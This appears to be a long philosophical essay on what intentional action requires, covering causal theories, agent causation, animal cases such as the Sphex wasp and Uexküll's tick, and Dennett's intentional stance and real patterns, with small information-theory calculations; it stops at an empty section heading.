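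Suppose that a person could do any of eight things next and that each is equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If an intention raises the probability of one option to 90% and leaves the other seven to share the remaining 10% equally, the uncertainty falls to

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(70) ≈ 0.75 bits

The intention has made this step more predictable, but a constraint can also make behaviour more complex. Juarrero distinguishes constraints that apply regardless of context from those that depend on it. A loaded die favours the same number on every throw, whereas in English the letter u becomes much more likely after a q. Without constraints of the second kind, letters could not form words. Similarly, someone who intends to buy milk usually turns left at the corner, but turns right if the road is closed. The intention constrains each step according to the surroundings and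 the steps already taken, so a long and varied journey can have a single goal.

Juarrero's model explains how the organisation of a whole system could affect its parts without being another event in a chain. It also explains why Davidson's unnerved climber doesn't let go intentionally, because an intention that merely sets off a panic no longer constrains what the hand does. But patterns that constrain their parts are common in nature, even in things that have no intentions, such as oil. When heat passes up through a thin layer of oil, the oil can form a regular arrangement of circulating cells, and each cell channels the movement of its molecules.

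Juarrero would reply that an intention constrains behaviour through its meaning, which must carry through into the movement. This excludes the oil, but it makes meaning the feature that distinguishes intentional action. Her dynamical model then explains how a meaningful state could control a body, but not what gives the state its meaning.

### O'Brien's computer and the disappearing agent

All these theories describe something that happens inside a system, and it may seem that no such description could amount to the system's doing something. O'Brien presses this worry with a complex computer that has states like beliefs and desires, including one desire that its designer gave it. When the computer is in a certain informational state, there is an 80% chance that it suppresses this desire and a 20% chance that the desire motivates and guides some purposeful behaviour. Neither the designer nor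 the immediate surroundings wholly determine which happens. The computer therefore has some causal independence from both, but O'Brien doubts that it controls its own behaviour.

The figures support her doubt. Although the designer cannot predict a single case, in 1,000 independent cases the expected number of suppressions is 800, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 12.6

The total will therefore fall between about 775 and 825 around 95% of the time. If the designer chose the 80%, the designer has fixed the long-run pattern of behaviour. Changing the odds to 50–50 would raise the entropy of each outcome from 0.72 bits to 1 bit without giving the computer any more control. Whatever the odds, nothing in the example makes suppression more likely when acting on the desire would be a bad idea.

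We could improve the computer so that it nearly always suppresses the desire when acting on it would do harm, and rarely suppresses it otherwise. Its behaviour would then depend on something like a reason. Critics of causal theories would still object that intentional actions are things an agent performs, and that when one event in the computer's circuits causes another, the computer isn't performing anything. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

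Thomas Nagel described the problem as arising from an external view of the world, in which everything a person does is part of a larger course of events "that no one 'does' but ...". Hornsby imagines someone reading a detailed account of the nerve impulses and chemistry behind an arm movement that doesn't mention the organism they occur in. This reader could understand how the arm came to rise but would not find anyone raising it. Calling some of the events second-order volitions would not help, since these would be further things that happen.

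O'Brien summarises several replies from causal theorists. One is that the relevant events are the agent's own thoughts, so the account already includes the agent. Another is that if the computer does not seem to be an agent, this may be because terms like "desire-like state" leave out most of what real desires involve. Causal theorists also reply that the thoughts must guide a movement as it unfolds, not just start it. Some argue that their critics rely on unclear intuitions, exaggerate the agent's role and neglect what human action has in common with that of other animals.

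I find the first reply persuasive up to a point.

An animal digests its food even though every step happens in its stomach or gut, and nobody objects that an explanation of those steps leaves out the animal. A detailed account of action may likewise describe an agent doing something without using the word "agent". But animals do not digest on purpose, so causal theorists still have to explain which events amount to acting. Higher levels of thought help little with this. A successful explanation should already cover a cat stalking a bird, though the cat has no second-order volitions. If the explanation fails for the cat, it is hard to see why adding more events of the same kind would make it succeed for us.

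### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe starts by asking when the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a person's reason, applies to what someone is doing, rather than starting from events that precede the action. In her best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a man is moving his arm up and down. Why? He is operating a pump. Why? He is pumping water to a house. Why? The water is poisoned, and he wants to kill the people who live there to bring about world peace.

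Each answer describes the same action more broadly, and the answers are related as means and ends. If the man sincerely replied that he was not aware of pumping water, he would not be pumping it intentionally, though he might still be moving his arm intentionally. The question therefore identifies the descriptions under which an action is intentional.

Anscombe calls an agent's grasp of what he is doing practical knowledge. Borrowing a phrase from Aquinas, she describes it as "the cause of what it understands", whereas ordinary knowledge comes from the things known. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what the shopper did. Anscombe also holds that agents know what they are doing without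 observation. For example, you can know what you are writing on a board without looking at it.

This knowledge is not a higher level of thought in Frankfurt's sense. The man at the pump does not need an opinion about his motives, and his knowledge of what he is doing is not a separate event that accompanies the pumping. That knowledge helps make his movements the poisoning of a household instead of exercise. This fits Anscombe's view that nothing added to a bare movement can make it an action.

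Her claim that agents must know what they are doing is probably too strong. Davidson describes a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and doubts that he is succeeding. If all ten are legible, he made them intentionally without knowing that he was making them. Also, according to the encyclopedia, "I didn't realise I was doing that" normally expresses a complete lack of awareness. The reply therefore shows at most that people cannot be wholly unaware of what they do intentionally. The man with the carbon copies meets this weaker condition because he knows what he is trying to do.

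### Agents as causes

Another way to keep the agent in the account is to say that agents themselves are causes. Roderick Chisholm defended this view in a 1964 lecture that Watson also reprinted. Suppose one man shoots another. If earlier events outside the shooter's power caused the shot, Chisholm argues, he could not have refrained and is not responsible for it. If nothing caused the shot, nobody is responsible. Chisholm concludes that the shooter himself must have caused some event involved in the shooting, presumably one in his brain, and that no other event caused it.

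Chisholm admits that it is hard to say how an agent's causing a brain event differs from the event's just happening. He answers only that in one case the agent caused it. Frankfurt objects that a rabbit might perform the same miracle whenever it moves its leg, since nothing in Chisholm's account limits the power to humans. The account also does not explain why a rabbit should have the power when a computer or a stone does not.

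Hornsby rejects the idea that agents intervene in a stream of events to cause their own actions. On her account, someone raises her arm intentionally if and only if she tries to raise it and, in trying, exercises her capacity to raise it at will, so that it rises because she tries. Paralysis destroys this capacity, and a neuroscientist who takes over the arm prevents her from exercising it. Hornsby accepts that the account is circular, because it explains raising an arm intentionally in terms of the capacity to do so. She adds that such capacities depend on the causal complexity of human beings, which means that complexity helps enable us to act but does not define acting.

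Helen Steward gives biology a larger role in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). She argues that animals, including many that cannot reflect on their motives, have a power to settle what their bodies will do. They have this power because they are organised hierarchically, so that the whole animal can affect what happens in its parts. She also thinks an animal can settle something only if earlier events have not already settled it, so she holds that agency is incompatible with determinism. Many philosophers reject that claim, but her view allows Frankfurt's rabbit to have a power to act without that power being a miracle.

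Potter and Mitchell (2022) try to state the required organisation in scientific terms in *Naturalising Agent Causation*. They distinguish two ways of explaining an agent away. Vertical reductionism replaces a large-scale description of a whole system with a small-scale one, for example by describing a whole brain as a collection of atoms. Horizontal reductionism attributes what the system does to one of its parts, which can be described at any scale. The part might be a group of neurons or a belief, so they count the standard causal theory as horizontal reductionism. Another threat is external determinism, the view that a system's surroundings determine everything it does.

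| Threat | Supposed real cause | Potter and Mitchell's response |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical reductionism | The smallest physical components of the whole system | Small-scale physics leaves some outcomes open, and many small-scale arrangements can realise the same large-scale state |
| Horizontal reductionism | One part or state of the system | The parts sustain and constrain one another, so we cannot isolate one of them as the cause |
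| External determinism | The surroundings | The system is active on its own account, and outside signals only adjust what it is already doing |

They offer eight criteria, each a matter of degree. An agent must have a boundary that keeps it out of equilibrium with its surroundings, and it must persist. A living thing persists as a pattern, even as its atoms are replaced. An agent must also generate activity from within. In brain-imaging studies, for example, a task typically changes activity in the relevant areas by only 1–2% of the background level. The other criteria are integration, indeterminacy at small scales, large-scale states that different small-scale states can realise, a history that has shaped the system, and norms that apply to the system as a whole, so that things can go well or badly for it.

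The criteria describe much richer organisation than a stack of controllers or a random choice between two outcomes. But a bacterium has a boundary, persists and is active from within, and it seems to meet most of the other criteria to some degree. Even if this makes the bacterium itself the cause of its swimming, it does not follow that it swims on purpose. Similarly, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) argues that the evidence does not support the literal claim that developing organisms purposively control their own development, although an embryo's development is highly organised.

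### Constituting agency or making it possible

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that an agent needs some inner organisation, but they disagree about whether the right organisation constitutes agency or only makes it possible. Causal theorists hold that for a person to act is for suitable mental states to cause and guide a movement, so a complete description of the organisation would settle whether the person acted. Hornsby holds that the organisation gives a human being the capacity to act, but that only the human being exercises that capacity, and that we cannot describe its exercise without saying who is doing what.

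Jaegwon Kim raised a difficulty for views like Potter and Mitchell's, on which the whole agent has a causal power of its own. If small-scale physical conditions fix everything about the whole, it is unclear what is left for the whole to cause. Potter and Mitchell answer that small-scale physics does not fix every outcome. But indeterminacy alone gives an agent no more control than O'Brien's computer has, so the agent's organisation must explain how the agent settles what physics leaves open. A causal theorist could accept that explanation and treat it as an account of what the agent's control is.

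If organisation constitutes agency, a version of the sufficiency claim might be true for a measure that detects exactly the right organisation. Such a measure would have to give a low score to Frankfurt's layers of desire when only their number increases, and a high score to a cat that has no such layers. It would measure a kind of organisation more than an amount of complexity. If organisation only makes agency possible, complexity can support at most the necessity claim. Experiments are unlikely to decide between these positions, because both sides can accept the same facts about an animal's brain and behaviour. Causal theorists could strengthen their case by describing the right organisation without presupposing that anyone is acting, which Davidson despaired of doing.

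## How organisms differ in what they perceive and can do

A cat has no second-order volitions, but it seems to act in a fuller sense than a bacterium does, and a bacterium in a fuller sense than a storm. Philosophers and biologists have tried to explain these differences by listing the capacities that agents need. If an amount of complexity were enough to define intentional action, they could count parts or levels instead.

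### A bee, a cat and a child

O'Brien builds up her conditions for intentional agency by asking what simpler creatures lack. She starts with two weak requirements. An intentional agent must be able to behave purposefully, and states that are about something must help to generate and guide its behaviour. A bee flying towards nectar seems to meet both, if we grant that the state that registers the nectar is about nectar.

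O'Brien then supposes that the bee keeps trying to reach the nectar despite abundant evidence of a barrier it cannot pass. This bee lacks flexibility. To be flexible, it would have to revise its information rationally when it learned something new. It would also need desires, which represent how things could be and motivate the creature to bring them about. Registering nectar triggers this bee's flight directly, so it has no desire that evidence of the barrier could suppress. O'Brien adds that an agent needs control over its own behaviour and some independence from the desires its biology or designer gave it.

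O'Brien's second example, a cat, does better than her first. The cat is stalking a pigeon when it notices a large dog, so it retreats to lie in the sun and watches for the dog to leave. O'Brien supposes that the cat feels excitement and then fear, but cannot judge that the dog is a reason to retreat or recognise that it has two options. Her third example is a child who reaches for an apple and sees her friend frown. The child thinks that taking the apple would be wrong because it belongs to her friend, and decides to leave it.

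| Condition | Bee | Cat | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposeful behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance by states that are about something | Granted for argument | Yes | Yes |
| Flexibility | No, by supposition | Yes | Yes |
| Rational revision of information | No, by supposition | Plausibly | Yes |
| Desire | No, by supposition | Yes | Yes |
| Independence from given desires | No | Plausibly | Plausibly |
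| Control over its behaviour | Doubtful | Plausibly | Plausibly |
| Response to reasons as reasons | No | No | Yes |
| Decision between options | No | No | Yes |

The bee in the table is invented, and real bees can be more flexible. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch a trained bee move the farthest of three balls to a target to earn sugar water. When the observers had their turn, they usually moved the nearest ball instead. The cat's independence from its surroundings is also less certain than the table suggests. O'Brien requires an ability to suppress desires without the immediate surroundings determining that suppression, but in her story the cat stops hunting because it sees the dog.

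O'Brien prefers to use responding to reasons and making decisions to distinguish kinds of intentional agent, so cats count as intentional agents. She wants to exclude bees because a category containing both insects and human planners would support few interesting generalisations. This practical concern is a weak reason for denying that bees ever act on purpose. She also tentatively suggests that all intentional agents have a first-person perspective, so that how things feel to them helps guide what they do, but she admits that some agents, perhaps artificial ones, may feel nothing.

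Creatures that meet more of these conditions will probably have more complex brains, but extra complexity doesn't necessarily help a creature meet them. If a bee had twice as many neurons for smell, its brain would be more complex, but it might still be unable to stop trying to reach nectar behind glass.

### The wasp that repeats itself

Philosophers' favourite example of inflexible behaviour is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow, goes in alone as if to check for problems, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, this once happened forty times in a row. Daniel Dennett retold the story over three decades, and Douglas Hofstadter coined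 the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is purely mechanical.

In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origins and found that the evidence was mixed from the beginning. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony soon started dragging the cricket straight in, the first of them after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp, which abandoned the extra inspections within eight trials on each of the three days they described. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, although his likely source mentions it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

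Jane Brockmann ran a much more careful test, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and took the prey in directly, and five gave up looking for it. The other four did not finish, for other reasons.

The routine may also be more sensible than it looks. Brockmann thought it helps the wasp deal with prey that can get stuck in the burrow. Walter Teschner, who studied related wasps in the 1950s, pointed out that some of them use the visit to turn round, so they cannot skip it. He also watched a wasp whose burrow was on a steep slope lose its caterpillar six times. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped the caterpillar by the middle, dragged it above the opening and used its legs to brake it while turning.

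Keijzer's history shows that not all these wasps are rigid, but it does not show that they intend anything. A program could escape the loop by counting its inspections and skipping the sixth. Getting stuck does not rule out intention either, since O'Brien notes that people who behave compulsively may still be intentional agents. A man who checks his front door forty times checks it on purpose each time. Teschner's wasp on the slope is more interesting than either result because it found a new means to the same end.

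Keijzer suggests that the story appeals to people partly because the experimenter seems to have complete control over the wasp. He cites a 2003 study by Barrett and Johnson, in which objects that normally looked alive no longer did when viewers could start the display themselves. If he is right, the wasp seems to change from agent to mechanism partly because the observer appears to control it.

### Agents without minds

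O'Brien starts with human beings and moves to simpler agents. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler agents. Another approach starts with single cells. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, propose that every agent meets three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

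A system has individuality when it creates the distinction between itself and its surroundings. A living cell does this by continually rebuilding its own parts, including the membrane that encloses them. By contrast, a desk, a lamp and a computer form a single "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues describe this with three equations, which we can write as

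dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), over some interval T

Here S is the state of the system and E is the state of its surroundings. The first two equations describe how each changes under the influence of both. Q is the set of conditions that govern this interaction, and p is a part of Q that the system can change. Someone diving off a cliff uses their muscles to change p from contact with solid ground to free fall. Someone who slips does not make this change, although the two falls may be almost identical after the first split second. Statistics computed from the whole fall could easily miss the difference.

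Normativity means that an interaction can succeed or fail by the system's own standards. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from within an individual but serves none of that individual's goals. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits by its own standards, but the mother is the active one. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions if its metabolism helps to regulate the swimming.

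A hurricane arguably maintains itself, because its winds draw heat and moisture from warm water, which in turn drive the winds. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) reports Di Paolo's view that a cognitive agent must also be adaptive, meaning that it can improve its situation when conditions threaten it. Over cold water, a hurricane's winds weaken and draw up less moisture, which weakens them further, and the hurricane does nothing to compensate. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* may have far fewer moving parts, but when food becomes scarcer along its path, it changes direction more often, which gives it a chance of finding a better route.

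Machines often compensate for changes in their condition. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, returns to its dock when its battery runs low. But its motor and casing would last if it sat unused, so they do not depend on its activity as a cell's parts depend on the cell's activity. Its designer also chose the battery level at which it returns. Barandiaran and colleagues do not count a system as an agent if it only satisfies standards imposed from outside, and adding more sensors or code to the vacuum cleaner would not give it standards of its own. But they do not require agents to be alive. In principle, a network of habits or patterns of brain activity could sustain itself and generate its own standards, and so could an artificial system with the right organisation.

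This also helps answer the objection that people often act against their own survival, for example by smoking. A smoker's habit can sustain itself even as it damages the body. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, so the norms need not all be biological.

The definition has trouble with bacteria themselves. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, which suggests that it can steer without checking whether a chemical is nourishing. Barandiaran and colleagues require the whole system to take part in regulation, and leave open how to treat mechanisms, such as reflexes, that work independently but still benefit the organism. They also admit that a modeller often has to choose what to treat as a condition of the interaction and what as an ordinary variable.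 They mention comparing the complexity of the mechanism with that of the interaction as a possible alternative, but think that connecting the asymmetry to the system's norms is more promising.

Tyler Burge's account of "primitive agency" also counts very simple organisms as agents. For Burge, a paramecium acts when it swims, because swimming is coordinated behaviour of the whole organism that comes from its central capacities and serves its needs. The organism does not have to perceive or represent anything. Storms and ordinary machines have no biological needs, so they do not act in this sense, however complex they are. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, objects that the account is trivial because no evidence could refute it. It is fair to ask what "central" means here, since a paramecium has no brain that could mark some capacities as central.

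Burge does not think that action this simple amounts to perception. According to the review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he considers perception a real "cut in nature", although a physiological continuum runs from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision. If he is right, a gradual increase in complexity can accompany a difference in kind, and we could not tell from the measurements alone where that difference lies.

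Fulda's *Natural Agency* (2017) defends an ecological view of agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities and dangers that surroundings offer a particular organism. Bacteria have this capacity, so they are agents, but they lack the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that cognitive agents have. A storm has no goals, so nothing is an opportunity for it. Fulda distinguishes bacteria from "mere machines" by how adaptive they are. This may exclude most machines now, but it would exclude future machines less reliably than Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement, because engineers can make machines more adaptive.

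Djedovic (2020), in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, suggests that simple agents respond directly to what their surroundings offer, while cognitive agents can respond to how they take the world to be. This difference may separate a bacterium's agency from intentional action. In Davidson's example of a man who tips out his coffee believing that it is tea, we need to know what the man believes to say what he does intentionally. If a bacterium does not take the world to be any particular way, it is hard to see how its swimming could be intentional under one description and not another.

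### What an animal takes in

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, made up of the features that matter to it. His best-known example, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), is a female tick waiting on a twig. The smell of butyric acid from a mammal's skin makes it let go. If it lands on hair, it crawls around until it feels warm skin, and then it bites. He thought the tick's behaviour was more reliable because its world contained so few features. The example is simplified, since real ticks also respond to other cues, such as carbon dioxide.

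A honeybee in the same meadow can use the colour and scent of flowers, the position of the sun and the time of day. It may find its way back to the hive by matching what it sees to a remembered sequence of views, according to a proposal that Barandiaran and colleagues cite. The bee has no use for the smell of a passing deer, which is decisive for the tick.

Some invented figures show how different their problems are. Suppose that a mammal passes the tick in one hour out of every thousand. The entropy of the signal it is waiting for is

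0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits per hour

Suppose that where the bee flies next depends on which of four kinds of flower is in bloom, which of eight directions leads to the hive, and whether it is morning or afternoon. If all the combinations are equally likely, each choice depends on

log₂(4 × 8 × 2) = 6 bits

and the bee makes many choices an hour. The meadow's contextual complexity is therefore much greater for the bee than for the tick, although a botanist would describe the same meadow in both cases.

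Contextual complexity must include only what an animal uses. A camera beside the meadow could record two million pixels per frame without changing what it does in response. It also matters whether the animal uses features separately or together. The tick responds to one cue after another, whereas the bee may need to combine the sun's position with the time of day to find its direction. Information theorists use the term *synergy* for information that features provide only in combination.

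Pollon argues that even very simple organisms, such as a single-celled alga and a water flea, move towards the best overall place for them, given several features that often compete. But an organism can take in much less than the complexity of its path suggests, as with Simon's ant. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that when *E. coli* swims up a chemical gradient, an observer sees a long path through space, while the bacterium detects only rises and falls in one concentration and has no access to its own position.

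Peter Godfrey-Smith connects these differences to the function of cognition, which he argues in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996) is to help an agent deal with environmental complexity. This is his environmental complexity thesis. By complexity he means variety, and which kinds of variety matter depends on the organism.

Responding to more of this variety is not always an advantage. Suppose that a wasp's burrow is safe on 90% of occasions, and that a cue tells the wasp correctly whether it is safe 80% of the time. A wasp that ignores the cue and always drags its prey in is right 90% of the time, while one that follows the cue is right only 80% of the time. If the burrow is safe on only 60% of occasions, following the cue becomes the better policy. The costs of mistakes matter too. Let a needless refusal cost 1 unit and using an unsafe burrow cost 10. Even with a burrow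 that is safe 90% of the time, ignoring the cue costs 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit on average, while following it costs

0.1 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.38 units

A wasp that keeps checking its burrow may therefore be following a good policy. But Godfrey-Smith's thesis is about what cognition is for, and does not imply that everything that copes with a complex environment has cognition. A tortoise's shell, for example, protects it against many different dangers without detecting any of them.

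### Does perceiving more make an action more intentional?

Davidson's light switch example suggests an answer. If the person had seen the burglar, they could have flipped the switch to alert him, and alerting him would then have been intentional too. Seeing the burglar would give them something more to intend, but it wouldn't make flipping the switch any more intentional, because they do that on purpose either way.

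Perceiving more can give an agent better control over what it does, but it does not make its actions more intentional. A driver who can feel ice through the steering wheel is better able to avoid skidding. A beginner at darts throws at the bullseye just as intentionally as a champion does, although the champion perceives more and is much more likely to hit it.

Perception limits what a creature can intend. Uexküll's tick cannot intend to bite a deer instead of a dog, because both produce the same three signals. To intend something, an agent must be able to represent the difference it is trying to make, though it need not perceive that difference at the time. This supports a piecemeal version of the necessity claim, on which more elaborate intentions require richer capacities. It does not establish a single level of contextual complexity below which nothing acts intentionally, since someone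 can intentionally raise a finger in a dark, silent room, which depends very little on the surroundings.

### Whether animals act intentionally

Aristotle held that animals move voluntarily but kept "action" in the strict sense for mature human beings, who can deliberate. Davidson went further. He argued that intentional action requires beliefs, and that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, because a believer must be able to grasp that it might be mistaken. He thought animals without language lack this concept and so do not act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he therefore seems committed to denying that they act at all, since on his criterion every action is intentional under some description.

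In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discussed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has climbed a different tree. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat is in the oak, or in the oldest tree? We could ask a person, but nothing the dog does seems to settle the question. This is a serious difficulty for intentional action too, since whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described.

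The difficulty may show only that an animal's thoughts are less specific than ours. Observations can still rule out some descriptions of what a dog is doing. If a dog barking at a tree stops and gives chase when it sees the cat run across the lawn, it was probably not barking just to bark at the tree. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, argues that animals can act for reasons without having concepts of those reasons. On this view, what an intentional agent perceives makes an action reasonable given what it intends, rather than producing a fixed response. The agent can also pursue the same end by different means, so that when it fails, it tries again and tries something else. Teschner's wasp on the slope seems to have done this. Anyone who finds it absurd to attribute intentions to a wasp must either explain its new grip as lucky variation or require more of an intentional agent than Hurley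 does.

In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2009) uses evidence about infants to challenge the link between agency and belief. In one experiment, seven-month-olds looked longer when one object seemed to set another moving without touching it, but not when people took the place of the objects. Infants of this age seem to distinguish things that move themselves from things that need a push, long before they attribute beliefs to anyone. Steward concludes that we have a basic concept of an agent that does not depend on the concept of belief, so animals could be agents even if Davidson is right that they have no beliefs. But the experiments are evidence about how humans think about agents, and they don't establish which animals fit the concept. Davidson could also reply that this basic concept is not the concept of *intentional* agency.

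Other philosophers argue that some animals have the capacities that sceptics deny them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kaufmann argued in 2015 that chimpanzees plan in a way that satisfies Bratman's theory of planning. Researchers still disagree about whether any animals have beliefs.

Much of what people do on purpose is habitual and involves no thoughts about their own thoughts, so it seems unfair to demand such thoughts of animals. Davidson could answer that people have the concept of belief even when they are not using it. Another argument is that if infants and other animals were not agents of any kind, it would be mysterious how human agency developed. This is a good reason to recognise a simpler kind of agency, but purposeful behaviour without intention might be enough to explain that development.

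The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls scepticism about animal agency "moribund", but philosophers still disagree about whether that agency is intentional. Anscombe thought animals act intentionally even though they cannot express their intentions in words. In the case of O'Brien's cat, the disagreement is about whether the cat must recognise the dog as a reason to retreat for its retreat to be intentional, or whether it is enough that the cat sees the dog, fears it and gives up the pigeon.

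## Agents and devices: comparing two descriptions of behaviour

The disagreement over O'Brien's cat is about what must happen inside an animal for it to act intentionally. For Daniel Dennett, by contrast, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Researchers have since turned this idea into a calculation that compares two descriptions of the same behaviour, one as the pursuit of a goal and one as a set of mechanical responses. The result depends on which description is simpler, however complex the system is.

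### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, we work out what a thing is made of and what acts on it, then apply the laws of physics. In the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what it is designed to do. We can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but we need physics to predict what it will do when filled with liquid helium.

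To take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will do what best serves those desires if the beliefs are true. In chess, this rarely identifies a single move, but it rules out most of them. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves, only six of which are reasonable. Assuming that the player wants to win reduces our uncertainty from log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits to at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits.

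The intentional stance can seem too easy to apply. Dennett imagines attributing to his lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. He does not count the lectern as an intentional system, because we already knew that it would not move and chose the belief and desire to fit. *Agents as Intentional Systems*, part of a survey of research on artificial agents, gives a similar example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. We could consistently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to, but a mechanical description is simpler. The survey therefore defines an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

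We can describe a thermostat as a mechanism ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that the two descriptions are about equally simple, which makes the thermostat a borderline case.

Dennett is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as the belief that the room is too cold, but these are hardly about heat, because the same mechanism with a different sensor and output could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving it an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each improvement makes the device harder to move to another job without rebuilding it, and makes it more reasonable to say that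 its states are about the temperature of this room.

Dennett notes that such improvements to the thermostat would require "vast complications of its inner structure". This supports a modest version of the necessity claim, on which specific beliefs, and so specific intentions, require a fairly complex system. But the extra parts help only because they connect the device to its surroundings in more ways. Adding a thousand gears between the sensor and the boiler would make the thermostat more complicated without making its beliefs any more specific.

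Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition" for explaining behaviour by goals. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different stimuli, and these episodes are unlikely to share any physiological feature that its other behaviour lacks. Explaining them by their goal groups them together. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism already accounts for every case, so a goal has nothing left to unify. Lorenz's mother duck is harder to classify. Bennett's condition seems to allow us to explain her separate responses by a desire to care for her young, but Seth warned against attributing that kind of single inner state to her. It would help to know whether she tries another way of protecting the duckling when one response fails.

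### When a pattern is real

If we need the intentional stance only because we can't predict human behaviour from physics, beliefs and desires might exist only in an observer's interpretation. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would not need to attribute beliefs to us, just as an engineer does not need to attribute them to a thermostat.

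Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements would also have placed the order and had the same effect on the market. Anyone who doesn't see what these movements have in common has missed a pattern. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

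Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses compression to say what makes a pattern real. He printed several pictures, each a grid of 900 dots forming five black bars on a white background, and had a computer get some of the dots wrong. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender could instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. If a fraction n of the dots are wrong at random, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 900 × H(n) bits, where H is the entropy of each dot's being right or wrong:

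| Dots that are wrong | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars adds only a few bits. In Dennett's view, a pattern is real if the data have some description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it. Describing the bars still saves well over 100 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but it saves nothing when half are wrong, so the pattern is then gone, even though the same program printed the picture.

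The same data can contain more than one real pattern. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer errors, and both can get rich. Dennett thinks that two interpretations of a person can also both predict well overall but differ on particular choices, such as whether she will order steak or lobster, without any deeper fact that makes one of them correct. Davidson thought that Charles's poisoner could be mistaken about which desire caused the poisoning, but on Dennett's view there may sometimes be no fact about which desire caused an action.

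One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It uses a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on is on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell is off. In principle, we could build a general-purpose computer from these cells, perhaps ten trillion of them, and program it to play chess. Anyone could predict its behaviour perfectly from Conway's rule, but only by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knew it was playing chess could instead predict its next move by looking for a good one, though they might be wrong. Dennett describes this as predicting "a chess player performing intentional actions".

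A grid of the same size filled with random cells would take at least as many bits to describe, but nobody could predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance. The case for taking that stance depends on how much work it saves, not on how large or intricate the system is.

The pattern might still come from the observer. With a contrived enough code, we could read a game of chess into any long series of changes, including those in a pile of sand. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) therefore proposes that a physical system properly instantiates a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. A code that reads chess into sand would fail this test because it would have to contain the whole game. Martínez also bases a criterion on conditional description length, the length of the shortest program that produces some data from other given information.

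### The agents-and-devices model

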